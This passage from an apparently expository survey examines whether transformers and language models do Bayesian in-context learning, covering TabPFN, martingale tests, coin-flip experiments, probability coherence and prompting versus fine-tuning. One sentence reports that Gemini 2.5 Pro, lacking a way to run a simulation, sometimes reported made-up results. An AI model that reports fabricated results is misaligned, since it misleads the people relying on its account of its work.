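Attention reduces variance automatically. Its weights sum to one, so each row's influence shrinks roughly as $1/n$ in a table of $n$ rows. Nagler proves for a one-layer transformer that the random part of the error then shrinks as $1/\sqrt{n}$. But distant rows always keep some influence, so there is no reason to expect the bias to disappear.

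Nagler checked this on simulated data with five features. TabPFN's variance kept falling as the tables grew, but its bias stopped falling at about 1,000 rows. Giving TabPFN only the rows closest to each new point reduced the bias further but slightly increased the variance. On longer tables, TabPFN therefore improved mainly by averaging out noise rather than by continuing to apply Bayes' rule.

Kang, Lee and Cheng (2026), in *Transformers Can Learn Posterior Predictive Distributions In-Context*, look at how a transformer could calculate the exact answer for Gaussian processes. The posterior mean requires solving a system of $n$ linear equations. Their construction starts from an estimate $u$ of zero everywhere, and each attention layer improves it using the errors on the known rows:

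$$u(x) \leftarrow (1 - \eta\sigma^2)\,u(x) + \eta \sum_{i=1}^{n} \kappa(x_i, x)\,\bigl(y_i - u(x_i)\bigr)$$

Here $\kappa$ measures how similar two inputs are, $\sigma^2$ is the noise variance and $\eta$ is the step size. The same layers calculate the variance in parallel, and a final feed-forward layer turns the mean and variance into probabilities for a set of buckets. The error from stopping after $L$ layers shrinks exponentially with $L$.

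A fixed step size can make the error grow on longer tables. Suppose all $n$ rows have the same input, with $\kappa = 1$. Each layer then multiplies the remaining error by $1 - \eta(n + \sigma^2)$. With $\eta = 0.01$ and little noise, this factor is about 0 for 100 rows, so one layer removes nearly all the error. For 300 rows the factor is about −2, so the error doubles in size at every layer. Dividing the attention weights by their sum makes the factor nearly independent of $n$.

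Kang and colleagues trained transformers on tables of 64 to 128 rows and tested them on tables of 40 to 200. Outside the training range, the error rose sharply without normalized attention but stayed stable with it. More layers and a wider range of training sizes also helped on longer tables. The theory shows that suitable weights exist, but not that ordinary training finds them.

### Features as evidence about the task

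The features of the new row can themselves be evidence about which task produced the table. *Characterizing the Separability Gap in Prior-Data Fitted Networks* (Kobialka, Hülskamp and colleagues, 2026) points out that earlier theory usually ignored this evidence. Suppose the prior contains two equally likely tasks. In task A, 20% of labels are positive and 20% of rows have a feature value of 1. In task B, both figures are 80%. The feature has no effect on the label within either task. If the first row has a feature value of 1, task B has a posterior probability of 80%, and the correct forecast of a positive label is 68%. Updating on labelled rows alone would leave the forecast at 50%.

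Training minimizes log loss, which favors the 68% forecast, and that forecast is right if the prior is right. But if the true source is missing from the training mixture, the posterior concentrates on the task that best fits the features and labels together, and the features can outweigh the labels.

For example, suppose 30% of labels in the real data are positive and 80% of rows have a feature value of 1. The table shows the divergence of the real data from each task, in bits per row.

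| Task | Labels | Features | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.04 | 1.20 | 1.24 |
| B | 0.84 | 0 | 0.84 |

With enough rows, the exact predictor converges to task B and gives a positive label a probability of 80%, although task A's forecast of 20% would be much closer to the truth. Kobialka and colleagues prove that the loss in label accuracy can be arbitrarily large. The problem disappears if the prior draws the features and the labeling rule independently, but the priors behind TabPFN and its main competitors do not.

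The link between features and labels can also be useful. When Kobialka and colleagues trained a network to read additional unlabeled rows, its accuracy on real tables rose by 0.4 to 1.1 percentage points. They do not know whether the link helps or harms current large models overall.

### Why single predictions do not give joint ones

A prior-data fitted network gives a separate distribution for each new row. Multiplying these distributions treats the rows as independent, which is wrong when they share an unknown source. If a coin is equally likely to have a bias of 0.2 or 0.8, each of its first 100 flips has a 50% chance of heads before any data arrive. The total number of heads will be close to 20 or close to 80, whereas independent flips with the same 50% chance would usually give between 40 and 60. A fair coin gives the same forecast for each flip, so the separate forecasts cannot distinguish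 the two situations. This matters for any quantity that combines several rows, such as total sales across a group of shops.

The chain rule provides the missing information. The network predicts the first row, a value sampled from that prediction is added to the context as if it were real data, and the network then predicts the second row. For the two-coin mixture, this procedure produces two heads with the correct joint probability of 0.34.

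Adding values one at a time is slow because a standard network reprocesses the entire context after each addition. *Efficient Autoregressive Inference for Transformer Probabilistic Models* (Hassan, Loka and colleagues, 2026) introduces a method that processes the original context once and keeps the added values in a separate buffer. For $N$ known rows and $K$ new ones, this reduces the attention computation from on the order of $K(N+K)^2$ to $N^2 + NK + K^2$. With 1,000 known rows and 16 new ones, that is about a sixteenth as much computation. In practice, the method was up to 20 times as fast, with nearly the same accuracy.

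A trained network's joint probabilities can depend on the order in which it predicts the rows, even when it ignores the order of the rows in its context, because each prediction order multiplies a different set of approximate conditional probabilities. Hassan and colleagues average over several prediction orders to reduce this dependence.

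## Testing pretrained language models for consistency with Bayes' rule

Researchers wrote the training mixture themselves for coins, Markov chains and synthetic tables, but they can't do this for web text. A source of web text might be an author, a topic, a website's template or some combination of these, and nobody knows how probable each source is. Researchers therefore have no exact Bayesian forecast to compare with a language model's. They also can't use the training loss to work out how much worse the model predicts than the Bayesian forecast would, because the loss equals that difference plus the entropy of the text, which is unknown.

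When no prior is fixed in advance, a useful test must rule out some combinations of forecasts under every prior. Such tests exist because Bayes' rule restricts how a predictor's forecasts relate to one another, even where it doesn't determine any single forecast.

### Why text might train a Bayesian predictor

*An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (Xie et al., 2022) makes the best-known case for this view. In its model of text, each document has a single hidden concept throughout, which sets the transition probabilities of a hidden Markov model. To predict such documents well, a network has to infer the concept from the text so far. The ideal prediction is the posterior predictive, with concepts as the sources.

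A typical prompt doesn't look like a training document. A few-shot prompt lists several solved examples of a task and then a new input, as in "France: Paris. Japan: Tokyo. Kenya:". The examples are independent, so the transitions between them rarely occur in ordinary text and can be misleading evidence about the concept. Xie and colleagues prove that the most probable output is still the right one in the limit of many examples. The main condition is that each example supplies more evidence for the true concept, against every alternative, than the transitions can supply against it.

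Suppose an example favours the true concept by 2 bits on average and a join can favour an alternative by at most 1.5 bits. The net evidence then averages at least 0.5 bits per example, so twenty examples shift the odds by a factor of about 1,000. If a join could favour an alternative by 2.5 bits, the theorem would give no guarantee. Longer examples help because they contain more evidence per join.

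The theorem assumes that the network reproduces the training distribution exactly and that the prompt's concept occurs in it. It also covers only the most probable output, which a network can identify even if its probabilities are inaccurate. Xie and colleagues trained transformers and LSTMs on a small artificial dataset built to the model's specification, and both learned from examples in the prompt. The ability disappeared when all the training documents shared one concept, and it didn't extend to concepts missing from training. These results show that training on a mixture of concepts can produce in-context learning, but they don't establish that web text is such a mixture.

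In *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers* (2022), Chan and colleagues trained transformers on sequences of handwritten characters and labels, and varied how the characters were distributed. In-context learning emerged when a character tended to appear several times within a sequence, when there were many rare characters, and when the same character could have different labels in different sequences. Text has all three properties. A surname may occur ten times in one article and almost nowhere else, and the meaning of "bank" depends on the document. The Bayesian account would predict in-context learning under these conditions, since the context then holds information that the weights can't usefully store.

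### The martingale property

Suppose a model reads some coin flips, generates one more flip from its own forecast, and reads that flip as if it were real. The generated flip contains no new information about the coin. The model's forecast may rise or fall after reading it, but it should not change on average. Formally, for every outcome $a$ and every $k \ge 1$,

$$P(x_{n+k} = a \mid x_{1:n}) = P(x_{n+1} = a \mid x_{1:n})$$

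Probabilists call a quantity a martingale if its expected next value equals its current value, so this condition is the martingale property.

The exact predictor for the two-coin mixture satisfies the martingale property. After one head, it forecasts heads with probability 0.68. If it then generates a head, its forecast rises to 0.765, and if it generates a tail, its forecast falls to 0.5. The probability-weighted average of these two forecasts is 0.68 × 0.765 + 0.32 × 0.5 ≈ 0.68, which equals the original forecast.

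Exchangeability guarantees this for any prior over coins. Given the flips so far, the next flip is heads if the continuation is HH or HT, and the one after it is heads if the continuation is HH or TH. Order doesn't matter, so HT and TH are equally probable (0.16 each here), and the two forecasts must agree. The same argument works for any later flip.

Not every Bayesian predictor has this property, because it depends on exchangeability. For example, if a known source repeats its last symbol 90% of the time, the exact forecast of heads after a head is 0.9 for the next symbol and 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82 for the one after. Forecasts for later symbols move closer to 0.5. A violation therefore shows that a predictor either is not exactly Bayesian or does not treat the data as exchangeable, but does not show which.

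### The test on language models from 2023

Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, ran this test on Llama 2, Mistral, GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and, in some experiments, GPT-4. Their motivating example is a drug trial with 100 patients, of whom 50 have reported results. A company could have a language model generate the other 50 results and use them to decide whether to stop the trial early. The order of the patients doesn't matter, so if the model's forecast for patient 51 changes depending on whether it fills in patient 51 or patient 100 first, the company has no clear answer.

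Each language model received a list of observations and generated many continuations. One check compared the average generated value at early and late positions. Another tested whether each value was as strongly correlated with distant values as with its neighbours, as it should be in exchangeable data. To allow for chance, the same procedure was run on a Bayesian predictor with a broad prior, and a language model's result counted as a violation only if it fell outside the range of the predictor's results.

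| Data | Observations given | Values generated | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coins of bias 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7 | 50 | 25 | Mostly in range, but not GPT-4 at 0.3 and 0.5 |
| The same coins | 50 | 100 | More frequent violations |
| Gaussian values with mean −1 | 100 | 50 | Clear violations by every model except GPT-3.5 |
| Symptoms and diagnoses in words | 80 | 40 | Violations by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 |

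Falck and colleagues also checked the models' uncertainty by estimating a coin's bias from each model's own continuations of a prompt containing $n$ flips. If the model is Bayesian, the spread of these estimates should shrink roughly as $1/\sqrt{n}$. The spread shrank too slowly for Llama 2 and GPT-3.5, and GPT-3.5 was overconfident when the prompt contained few flips. Mistral and the largest GPT-3 came closer to the Bayesian rate. Falck and colleagues concluded that their results falsified the hypothesis that in-context learning in language models is Bayesian.

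Failures on long continuations are weaker evidence than those on short ones because, as Falck and colleagues point out, the model has more chances to slip into some other kind of text. If the chance is 1% at each step, this will happen in 22% of continuations of length 25 and 63% of those of length 100. The researchers removed outliers and kept most continuations short to limit this effect. The Gaussian and clinical violations occurred at moderate lengths, so they are harder to explain this way.

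### Exchangeable data and the price of order

The most direct reply is that no language model was trained on exchangeable data. A list of heads and tails on the web may be a record of real coin flips, a textbook exercise, or a person's attempt at a random sequence, with too few long runs. An exact Bayesian predictor for web text would give some weight to each of these, and its forecasts would drift like those of the sticky source. This reply defends the hypothesis, but it also means that the martingale test can't refute the hypothesis without an assumption about how the model interprets the list. Nor does the reply help the drug company, because a model that treats patients as an ordered sequence is unsuitable for filling in a trial, whether or not it is Bayesian about something else.

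Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, accept that language models aren't exactly exchangeable and ask how much log loss this costs. Let $b$ be the exact forecast, $q_g$ the model's forecast when it reads the same observations in order $g$, and $\bar q$ the average of its forecasts over all orders. Then

$$\mathbb{E}_g\bigl[D(b\,\|\,q_g)\bigr] = D(b\,\|\,\bar q) + J$$

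where $J$, which is never negative, is the cost of using one arbitrary order instead of the average. Suppose the exact forecast is 0.5, and a model forecasts 0.6 after HT and 0.4 after TH. Its average forecast is perfect, so the first term is zero, but in either order it loses 0.029 bits. Such a model is Bayesian "in expectation" over orders, though not in any order that it actually reads.

On 256 binary observations, the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 was 0.020 bits per prediction worse than the exact predictor, and the 14-billion version was 0.011 bits worse. Chlon and colleagues used a reference prior that slightly favours extreme biases, and mixed 1% of a uniform forecast into the model's to avoid infinite losses. The smaller model's forecasts differed from the exact ones by about 4 percentage points on average. That is more than the roughly 3 points of uncertainty that remain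 about a fair coin's bias after 256 flips, so the model still does not use some of the evidence, even though the gap is small in bits.

With that many observations, any method that counts frequencies gives nearly the same forecast, so a good match is little evidence that a model follows Bayes' rule. Short contexts are more informative. After four observations, the smaller model's order-averaged forecast was much closer to the Bayesian one than to the raw frequencies. But raw frequencies are a weak alternative, because they give zero probability to any symbol that hasn't yet appeared. The comparison also rescales the model's probabilities for 0 and 1 to sum to one, although the model put about 9% of its probability on other tokens. By Chlon and colleagues' formula, that 9% adds 0.14 bits to the divergence, more than ten times the reported 0.011 bits.

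Chlon and colleagues trace much of the order sensitivity to positional encoding, which gives a transformer each token's position. Restarting the position numbers at every example, with weights and tokens unchanged, cut the variation between orders about 21-fold but made the predictions slightly worse. On a task where the first example had a special role, it raised the loss from 0.12 to 0.66 nats, so some tasks need the positional signal that causes order sensitivity in others. Small transformers trained without any positional encoding were completely unaffected by order, but they had an output stage that averages over positions, which made it impossible for them to respond to order. The result therefore doesn't show how a standard transformer without positional encoding would behave.

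The extra loss from sensitivity to input order varies a great deal between tasks. On a multiple-choice exam benchmark, averaging the smaller Qwen model's forecasts over 16 orders of the examples lowered the loss by only 0.002 nats. When the same model answered questions from retrieved passages, averaging over passage orders lowered the loss by 0.104 nats per token, about ten times the reduction for Llama 3.1 8B.

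Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *From Drift to Coherence*, object that lists of random numbers don't reflect how people use language models. They had Llama 3.1 8B answer the same multiple-choice question repeatedly, with each answer added to the context. Its average forecast drifted over roughly the first five answers, which violates the martingale property, and then settled. Starting the list with five answers, each sampled separately using the ordinary prompt, removed most of the drift. Kim and colleagues point out that a stable average is necessary but not sufficient for the martingale property. The forecast the model settles on can also differ from its answer when asked once, which is the answer most users see.

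### Coin flips in the prompt

After enough flips, any reasonable prior over a coin's bias leads to about the same forecast, so researchers can use a long list of flips to test a model while knowing little about its prior. Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025), in *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, gave such lists to open models with up to about 12 billion parameters. Before any flips, every model gave heads a higher probability than tails. Versions without instruction tuning typically gave heads a probability of 60% to 80%, even when the prompt stated a different bias. Three example flips improved the forecasts considerably, but some error remained after a hundred.

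To study the updates, they used 100 flips of a coin that changed from 75% heads to 25% after flip 50. Ordinary counting fitted the models' forecasts poorly. Counting with a discount $\gamma$ fitted much better:

$$\alpha \leftarrow \gamma\alpha + [\text{heads}], \qquad \beta \leftarrow \gamma\beta + [\text{tails}], \qquad P(\text{heads}) = \frac{\alpha}{\alpha+\beta}$$

The brackets equal 1 if the latest flip had that result and 0 otherwise. Exact counting has $\gamma = 1$. The best-fitting values ranged from 0.31 for an instruction-tuned Gemma 2 to 0.91 for an instruction-tuned Mistral, with 0.88 for Llama 3.1 8B. These values discount older flips heavily, although Gupta and colleagues describe the behavior as Bayesian updating with a slight discount. The total weight of all past flips can't exceed $1/(1-\gamma)$, which is 1.4 flips for that Gemma model and 11 for the Mistral one. With this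 limit, a predictor's estimate never converges to the bias of a fixed coin. Discounting older flips is sensible if the coin may change, as this one did, so the models may have had a prior that includes changing coins. The experiment can't distinguish that from an inability to use older flips.

The martingale test also fails to detect discounted counting. With $\alpha = \beta = 1$ and $\gamma = 0.5$, the forecast after a head is 0.75. The next forecast is 0.875 with probability 0.75 or 0.375 with probability 0.25, which averages to 0.75. The same calculation works for every history and every $\gamma$, so this predictor passes the test. Yet it forecasts 0.375 after HT and 0.625 after TH, which no prior over coins allows. Passing the martingale test is therefore weaker evidence than passing a direct test of whether order matters.

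*BayesBench* (Samanta, Magesh and colleagues, 2026) tested seven Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models with 3 to 70 billion parameters on 100 flips of coins with bias 0.25, 0.5 or 0.75. The smaller models' predictions often stayed too close to 0.5, while the larger models' predictions often moved too far towards 0 or 1. A prior can't easily explain the overshoot, because 75 heads in 100 flips point to a bias near 0.75 under any smooth prior over coins. The prompt may explain part of it. It included the instruction "Predict the next flip", and a model that has learned to give the most likely answer should predict heads nearly every time if the coin favours heads.

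Samanta and colleagues also presented the same flips either all in one message or one per conversation turn. The smaller models' forecasts differed visibly between the two formats. Both formats gave the same evidence about the coin, so these forecasts are inconsistent whatever prior over coins the models have.

### Recovering a prior from generated sequences

Falck and colleagues checked a model's uncertainty by estimating a coin's bias from the model's own continuations. Aswadi and colleagues use the same idea to find a network's prior and posterior. The method, predictive Monte Carlo, has four steps.

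1. Give the network a prompt, or an empty context to study its prior.
2. Let it generate a long continuation, sampling each item from its forecast and adding it to the context.
3. Estimate the source from the completed sequence, for example by the share of heads.
4. Repeat many times and collect the estimates.

De Finetti's theorem explains why this works. In an infinite exchangeable sequence, the share of heads converges to the bias of the hidden coin, so each continuation amounts to drawing a coin from the posterior. With an empty context, half of the exact two-coin predictor's continuations end up near 80% heads and half near 20%. After one head, 80% of them end up near 80% heads. The next-flip forecast is then 0.68, but a single coin of bias 0.68 would give the same forecast, and all its continuations would end up near 68% heads.

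Aswadi and colleagues first tried the method on a small transformer trained on coins with uniformly distributed biases. They generated 1,000 continuations of 450 flips each. With an empty context, the estimates of the coin's bias were spread almost evenly between 0 and 1, like the training prior. After 5 heads and 27 tails, the estimates closely followed the exact posterior, whose mean is 0.18.

Networks were then trained on a few sources from each of three families. The table compares the recovered posteriors with those of the memorizing and generalizing predictors. An unfamiliar prompt comes from a source not used in training.

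| Family | Estimate of the source | Training sources | Familiar prompt | Unfamiliar prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Urns with 12 types of ball | Share of each type | 8 | Memorizing | Memorizing |
| Regression in 8 dimensions | Least-squares fit | 8 | Memorizing | Neither |
| Markov chains on 10 symbols | Transition frequencies | 4 | Memorizing, less clearly | Memorizing, less clearly |

In all three families, the recovered prior matched the list of training sources. The recovered posterior also showed a transition from memorization to generalization as the number of training urns grew. Comparing next-ball forecasts on the same 16-ball prompts didn't show this transition.

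The mismatch in the regression row may come from the method rather than the network, because the estimates represent a posterior only if the continuations are close enough to exchangeable. Aswadi and colleagues did not verify that the continuations meet this requirement. Either exact exchangeability or the martingale property is sufficient. Weaker conditions allow the forecasts to drift on average if the drift fades. One version requires the drift to stay below a bound that tends to zero, and another requires its expected total size to be finite. A drift of $1/n$ at step $n$ meets the first requirement but not the second, because the sum of $1/n$ grows without limit.

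Aswadi and colleagues summarize other researchers' attempts to check these conditions on TabPFN. Nagler and Rügamer found that TabPFN violates the martingale property, so they use TabPFN only for the first step and then switch to an update rule that satisfies the property by construction. Ng and colleagues found that TabPFN also departs from the vanishing-drift condition. The resulting uncertainty intervals still contained the true value about as often as they should, which suggests that the condition is stricter than necessary. Fortini and colleagues tested whether the total drift is finite, but the result was inconclusive because estimating small average changes takes so many generated continuations. They later proposed a weaker condition that lets upward and downward drifts cancel. A small coin network passed their checks for this condition, but the result for TabPFN remained inconclusive.

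For now, predictive Monte Carlo is easiest to trust on synthetic tasks, where its output can be checked against a posterior that is already known. Language models have no known posterior to check against, and Aswadi and colleagues say it is unknown whether the method carries over to them. Discounted counting shows how it could fail. This predictor satisfies the martingale property, so its continuations converge, but always to all heads or all tails. After a single head, predictive Monte Carlo would therefore indicate that the coin always lands on the same side, with a 75% probability that the side is heads. On flips from a real coin, the same predictor's forecast would keep changing and never settle on either side.

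### Stated probabilities in current models

The leading models of 2026 reason in text before they answer, so researchers usually ask them to state a probability. This doesn't directly test the next-token forecasts that the optimality theorem describes. A model may work through Bayes' rule step by step in its reasoning even if its next-token forecasts don't follow a posterior over sources.

Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, measured how much the written reasoning contributes. In one task, a model had to use up to six experiments to identify which of eight fictional proteins it had. The prompt gave the prior and all the probabilities needed for an exact answer. Without reasoning, every model's posterior was far off, and by the end the models gave the right protein at least 30 percentage points less probability than an exact Bayesian agent that chose its own experiments.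 With reasoning, the newer open models came close to the exact posterior after any number of experiments. In a harder version with no closed-form solution, Gemini 2.5 Pro identified the need for a simulation but had no way to run one, and it sometimes reported made-up results. Once it could run code, it wrote a working simulation and matched the exact agent.

Filbry and colleagues also tested whether a model's stated probabilities are consistent with each other. If a model gives 60% to one outcome and 50% to the only alternative, someone can sell it bets on both for a total of 1.10 that are certain to pay back exactly 1. When related questions were asked in separate chats, more than half of the 30 scenarios contained an inconsistency of this kind for almost every model and rule tested. Within a single chat, the rate fell to 10% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and to one scenario in 30 for Gemma 4 31B.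 With its earlier answers in context, a model can adjust later ones to fit, so the single-chat result shows that it can apply the rules of probability. Separate chats are a better test of whether it has one stable set of beliefs.

*Latent Coherence* (Potash, 2026) tested the law of total probability, using separate calls throughout. Under this law, an event's probability must equal the average of its probabilities in each possible hidden state, weighted by how likely each state is. The posterior predictive is such an average.

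A prompt might contain a news source's track record and its report of some event. In separate calls, the model gives the probability of the event, the probability that the source is careful, and the probability of the event in each of two cases, a careful source and a careless one. Weighting the last two answers by the probability of each case gives a second estimate of the event's probability, which Potash compared with the direct answer. For the two-coin mixture after one head, this second estimate is 0.68. A model that answered 0.75 when asked directly would be off by 0.34 in log-odds, the unit used in the table below.

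Potash asked some questions in three wordings to separate instability from real inconsistency with Bayes' rule. Averaging several answers would reduce mismatch that changes at random with the wording, but not mismatch that persists under every wording.

| Model | Average mismatch | Persistent part | Variation between wordings |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.16 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.12 | 0.00 | 0.34 |
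| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 0.15 | 0.27 | 0.30 |
| Grok 4.7 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.51 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.26 | 0.28 | 0.50 |
| GLM 5.3 | 0.26 | 0.11 | 0.53 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.37 | 0.35 | 0.64 |

The persistent part is a root mean square over a subset of questions, so a few large errors can push it above the average mismatch, as they do for DeepSeek. It is clearly above zero for GPT-6.1 Sol, DeepSeek, Gemini and Haiku. For Opus, the estimate is zero, but the data are consistent with values up to 0.14. For the best two models, the direct and combined answers differ by less than 2 percentage points on average, a very different result from the coin experiments on small models.

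Almost all the mismatch arose when models had to turn words such as "usually" into numbers, or when the event required several linked claims to be true. When the prompt stated every probability, every model's average mismatch on the synthetic problems was at most 0.055. Models that reasoned longer were not more consistent. The two most consistent models used 400 to 500 tokens of reasoning per answer, while DeepSeek used almost 17,000.

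A model's answers can be consistent with Bayes' rule and still be wrong. GPT-6.1 Sol's direct answers were off from the true probabilities by 0.34 on average, about four times its mismatch. But within every model, questions with a larger mismatch tended to have larger errors. This is partly guaranteed, because two estimates that are far apart can't both be close to the truth. The size of the mismatch doesn't show which estimate is less accurate. On Potash's most inconsistent questions, Gemini's direct answers were usually the worse of the two, while for Haiku and DeepSeek the combined answers had the larger errors.

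## Prompting and fine-tuning a Bayesian predictor

People adapt a language model to a task mainly by writing a prompt, which leaves the weights unchanged, or by fine-tuning, which trains the model further on data for the task. For an exact Bayesian predictor, a prompt is extra context, so it only updates the posterior over sources. Fine-tuning changes the weights, which can alter the prior, add or remove sources, or change the rule that turns context into forecasts.

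When a network has been trained on coins with uniformly distributed biases, a prompt of eight heads and two tails raises its predicted probability of heads to 0.75, and later flips continue to change the prediction. Fine-tuning the network only on a coin that lands heads 20% of the time can make it predict 0.2 regardless of the prompt.

### When a prompt is enough

Genewein and colleagues study when a prompt can make a pretrained predictor match the best predictor for a target task. For the exact Bayesian predictor, such a prompt exists if the target is a single source in the training mixture. A long enough run of data from that source pushes the source's posterior probability towards one, so the forecasts come to match those of a predictor that knows the source.

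The most effective prompt need not look like typical data from the target. *Why Is Prompting Hard?* (Wenliang, Ruoss and colleagues, 2025) searched through every short prompt for predictors trained on coin flips. In one case, the training coins landed heads 20% or 70% of the time, and the target was the 70% coin. Each head multiplies the odds in favour of that coin by 3.5, and each tail multiplies them by 0.375. Ten flips with seven heads give odds of about 340 to 1, while ten heads give about 276,000 to 1. A prompt of all heads is therefore best, although the 70% coin produces ten heads in ten flips only 3% of the time. With a uniform prior over the coin's bias, the same prompt would raise the predicted probability of heads to 0.92, well above the target's 0.7.

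When the target was a coin with a 60% chance of heads, which was absent from training, the share of heads in the best prompts seemed unrelated to 0.6. For example, if the predictor forecasts only one flip, the best prompt of up to ten flips has five heads and five tails, which gives a forecast of 0.598. Someone who doesn't know the training mixture would have no reason to choose that prompt.

Good prompts were also hard to identify from data. With prompts of up to ten flips, an exhaustive search on trained transformers often missed the theoretically best prompt, even with 10,000 sequences from the target. Many prompts had nearly the same loss, so chance differences in the sample determined which one had the lowest measured loss.

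### Why no prompt turns a uniform prior into two coins

Now suppose the target is the two-coin mixture, with biases of 0.2 and 0.8, and the network was trained on uniformly distributed biases. Both coins lie within the training range. After a prompt with $h$ heads and $t$ tails, the posterior over the bias $\theta$ is the Beta$(1+h, 1+t)$ distribution:

$$P(\theta \mid h, t) \propto \theta^{h}(1-\theta)^{t}$$

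The second derivative of its logarithm is

$$-\frac{h}{\theta^2} - \frac{t}{(1-\theta)^2}$$

which is never positive. The posterior therefore has at most one peak, at $h/(h+t)$, and can't have separate peaks at 0.2 and 0.8. It is also too narrow. The two-coin prior has a variance of 0.09, whereas the uniform prior starts at 0.083 and has a variance of at most 0.0625 after a single flip.

The target two-coin predictor forecasts heads with probability 0.5 at first and 0.68 after one head. To match both forecasts, the exact uniform-prior predictor would need a prompt containing −0.11 heads and −0.11 tails. Prompts made of real flips only increase its loss. Over 50 flips from one of the two coins, the uniform-prior predictor without a prompt loses 2.12 bits more than a predictor that knows the coin, compared with 1.00 bits for the two-coin predictor. Prompting it with HT raises its extra loss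 to 2.21 bits.

Genewein and colleagues point out that the posterior has a single peak whenever the logarithms of the prior and the likelihood both curve downwards in this way, not only when the prior is uniform. Typical prompts also narrow the posterior, because data usually reduce uncertainty about the source.

Some priors do allow mixtures. With Huszár's 1/3 and 2/3 coins, any prompt with equal numbers of heads and tails leaves each coin with a posterior probability of 50%. An unusual prompt can even make the posterior more spread out than the prior. If 99% of training coins are fair and 1% always land tails, seven tails in a row raise the probability of the always-tails coin from 1% to 56%.

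A prompt also fails when the target requires behaviour that no source in the mixture has. For example, if every source is a coin with a fixed bias, no prompt makes the predictor expect strict alternation between heads and tails. This limit does not apply to a particular bias that never came up in training, because training included coins with similar biases.

### Tuning networks to one coin and to two

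Genewein and colleagues tested these limits on a one-layer LSTM and a one-layer transformer, which they had trained on coins with uniformly distributed biases. They tuned each network to either a 20% coin or the two-coin mixture, using sequences of 50 flips, and tested it on 2,048 sequences of 200 flips. They repeated every tuning run ten times.

They tried all 64 sequences of six flips as hard prompts, which are made of real tokens. A soft prompt consists of vectors that the network receives in place of token embeddings, and gradient descent adjusts these vectors to lower the loss on the target. Each soft prompt had six vectors of 128 numbers. For comparison, they tuned all the network's weights, only its input or output layer, or, in the transformer, a small correction to each attention matrix (low-rank adaptation, or LoRA).

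| Starting network | Target | Hard prompt | Soft prompt | Weight tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained | One coin | Short of the optimum | Optimal | Mostly near the optimum |
| Trained | Two coins | Short of the optimum | Better than no prompt, but short of the optimum | Optimal with full tuning or LoRA |
| Untrained transformer | Two coins, or uniform biases | Ineffective | Close to the optimum for 50 flips, then much worse | LoRA very effective |

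The hard prompts failed on the one-coin target because six flips are too few. The exact predictor's best six-flip prompt has one head and five tails, which gives a forecast of 0.25 and reduces the extra loss over the next 50 flips from 2.12 bits to 0.82. A prompt of 20 heads and 80 tails would reduce it to about 0.05 bits. The hard prompts failed on the two-coin target for a different reason, since more flips don't help. Lengthening the soft prompt from 6 vectors to 25 also made little difference on that target.

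No source assigns a probability to a soft prompt's vectors, so Bayes' rule has no likelihood to apply. The vectors' effect depends on how the network's circuits process inputs they never received in training. In the trained networks, one direction of the activations tracked the number of coin flips and another the ratio of heads to tails. Soft prompts moved the transformer to states away from those that real flips produce, but its later updates stayed stable.

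Soft prompts still followed the Bayesian pattern in the trained networks, reaching the optimum for one coin but not for two. On two coins, though, they improved on the untuned network, while no prompt made of real flips could improve the exact predictor. The results for the untrained transformer are further from the theory, because its random weights contain no learned prior for a prompt to condition. Soft prompts had very little effect on the untrained LSTM, so the architecture matters too. Genewein and colleagues say the limits of soft prompting are unclear.

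Weight tuning avoids the limit on mixtures but has two drawbacks. It makes the network worse on its original mixture, although this can be solved by keeping a copy of the old weights. It may also generalize less well than in-context learning. For larger models, Petrov and colleagues found that soft prompts and similar methods can bring out skills a model already has but may fail on new tasks that need different attention patterns.

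### Prompts that set a prior

The two-coin result depends on how the training data were grouped. Suppose each training sequence contains flips from several coins taken from one bag, with a marker at each change of coin. Some bags hold coins of every bias, while others hold only coins that land heads 20% or 80% of the time. A prompt with long runs from ten coins, all near 20% or 80% heads, would identify the second kind of bag, and the predictor would then use the two-coin prior for the next coin. This is consistent with the theory because the bag is now the source, so the two-coin mixture is a single source in a larger mixture.

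In *Multi-Task Bayesian In-Context Learning*, Zhu, Oermann and Cho (2026) trained transformers this way on regression. Each sequence began with 20 datasets of 50 examples each, followed by a target dataset. In the basic experiment, each task's weights were drawn from a Gaussian whose mean was fixed within a sequence but varied between −8 and 8 across sequences. The transformer had to infer the mean from the first 20 datasets and use it as prior knowledge for the target dataset. For linear regression, its predictions closely matched those of a slow sampling method that was given the same data and the correct form of the model.

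The transformer did better than the sampling method when the mean lay outside the training range and the target dataset was small. The sampling method uses the training prior, which assigns zero probability to means beyond 8. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the transformer extrapolated to new priors, which would be useful but is not exact Bayesian prediction for the training mixture.

Genewein and colleagues show that, in principle, for any computable distribution, including the two-coin mixture, some prompt can make Solomonoff induction approximate it. The prompt consists of longer and longer samples from the target and may have to be very long. They don't know whether short prompts would be enough. The coin experiment also does not rule out giving a language model a mixture as its prior, because ordinary text contains nested groups, such as articles by one author or reviews on one website.

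### Fine-tuning as a change of prior

In the simplest Bayesian account, fine-tuning changes the probabilities of the sources but not the sources themselves. Examples in a prompt could then reverse the change. Suppose fine-tuning on a coin that lands heads 20% of the time lowered the odds of the 80% coin to 1 to 1,024. Five heads in a row in the prompt would make the odds even again, because each head multiplies them by four.

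Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, turned this idea into a curve that they could fit to a model's predictions. After $n$ examples from one source, the expected probability of the next example is

$$\frac{\rho_+\,p_+^{Kn+1} + \rho_-\,p_-^{Kn+1}}{\rho_+\,p_+^{Kn} + \rho_-\,p_-^{Kn}}$$

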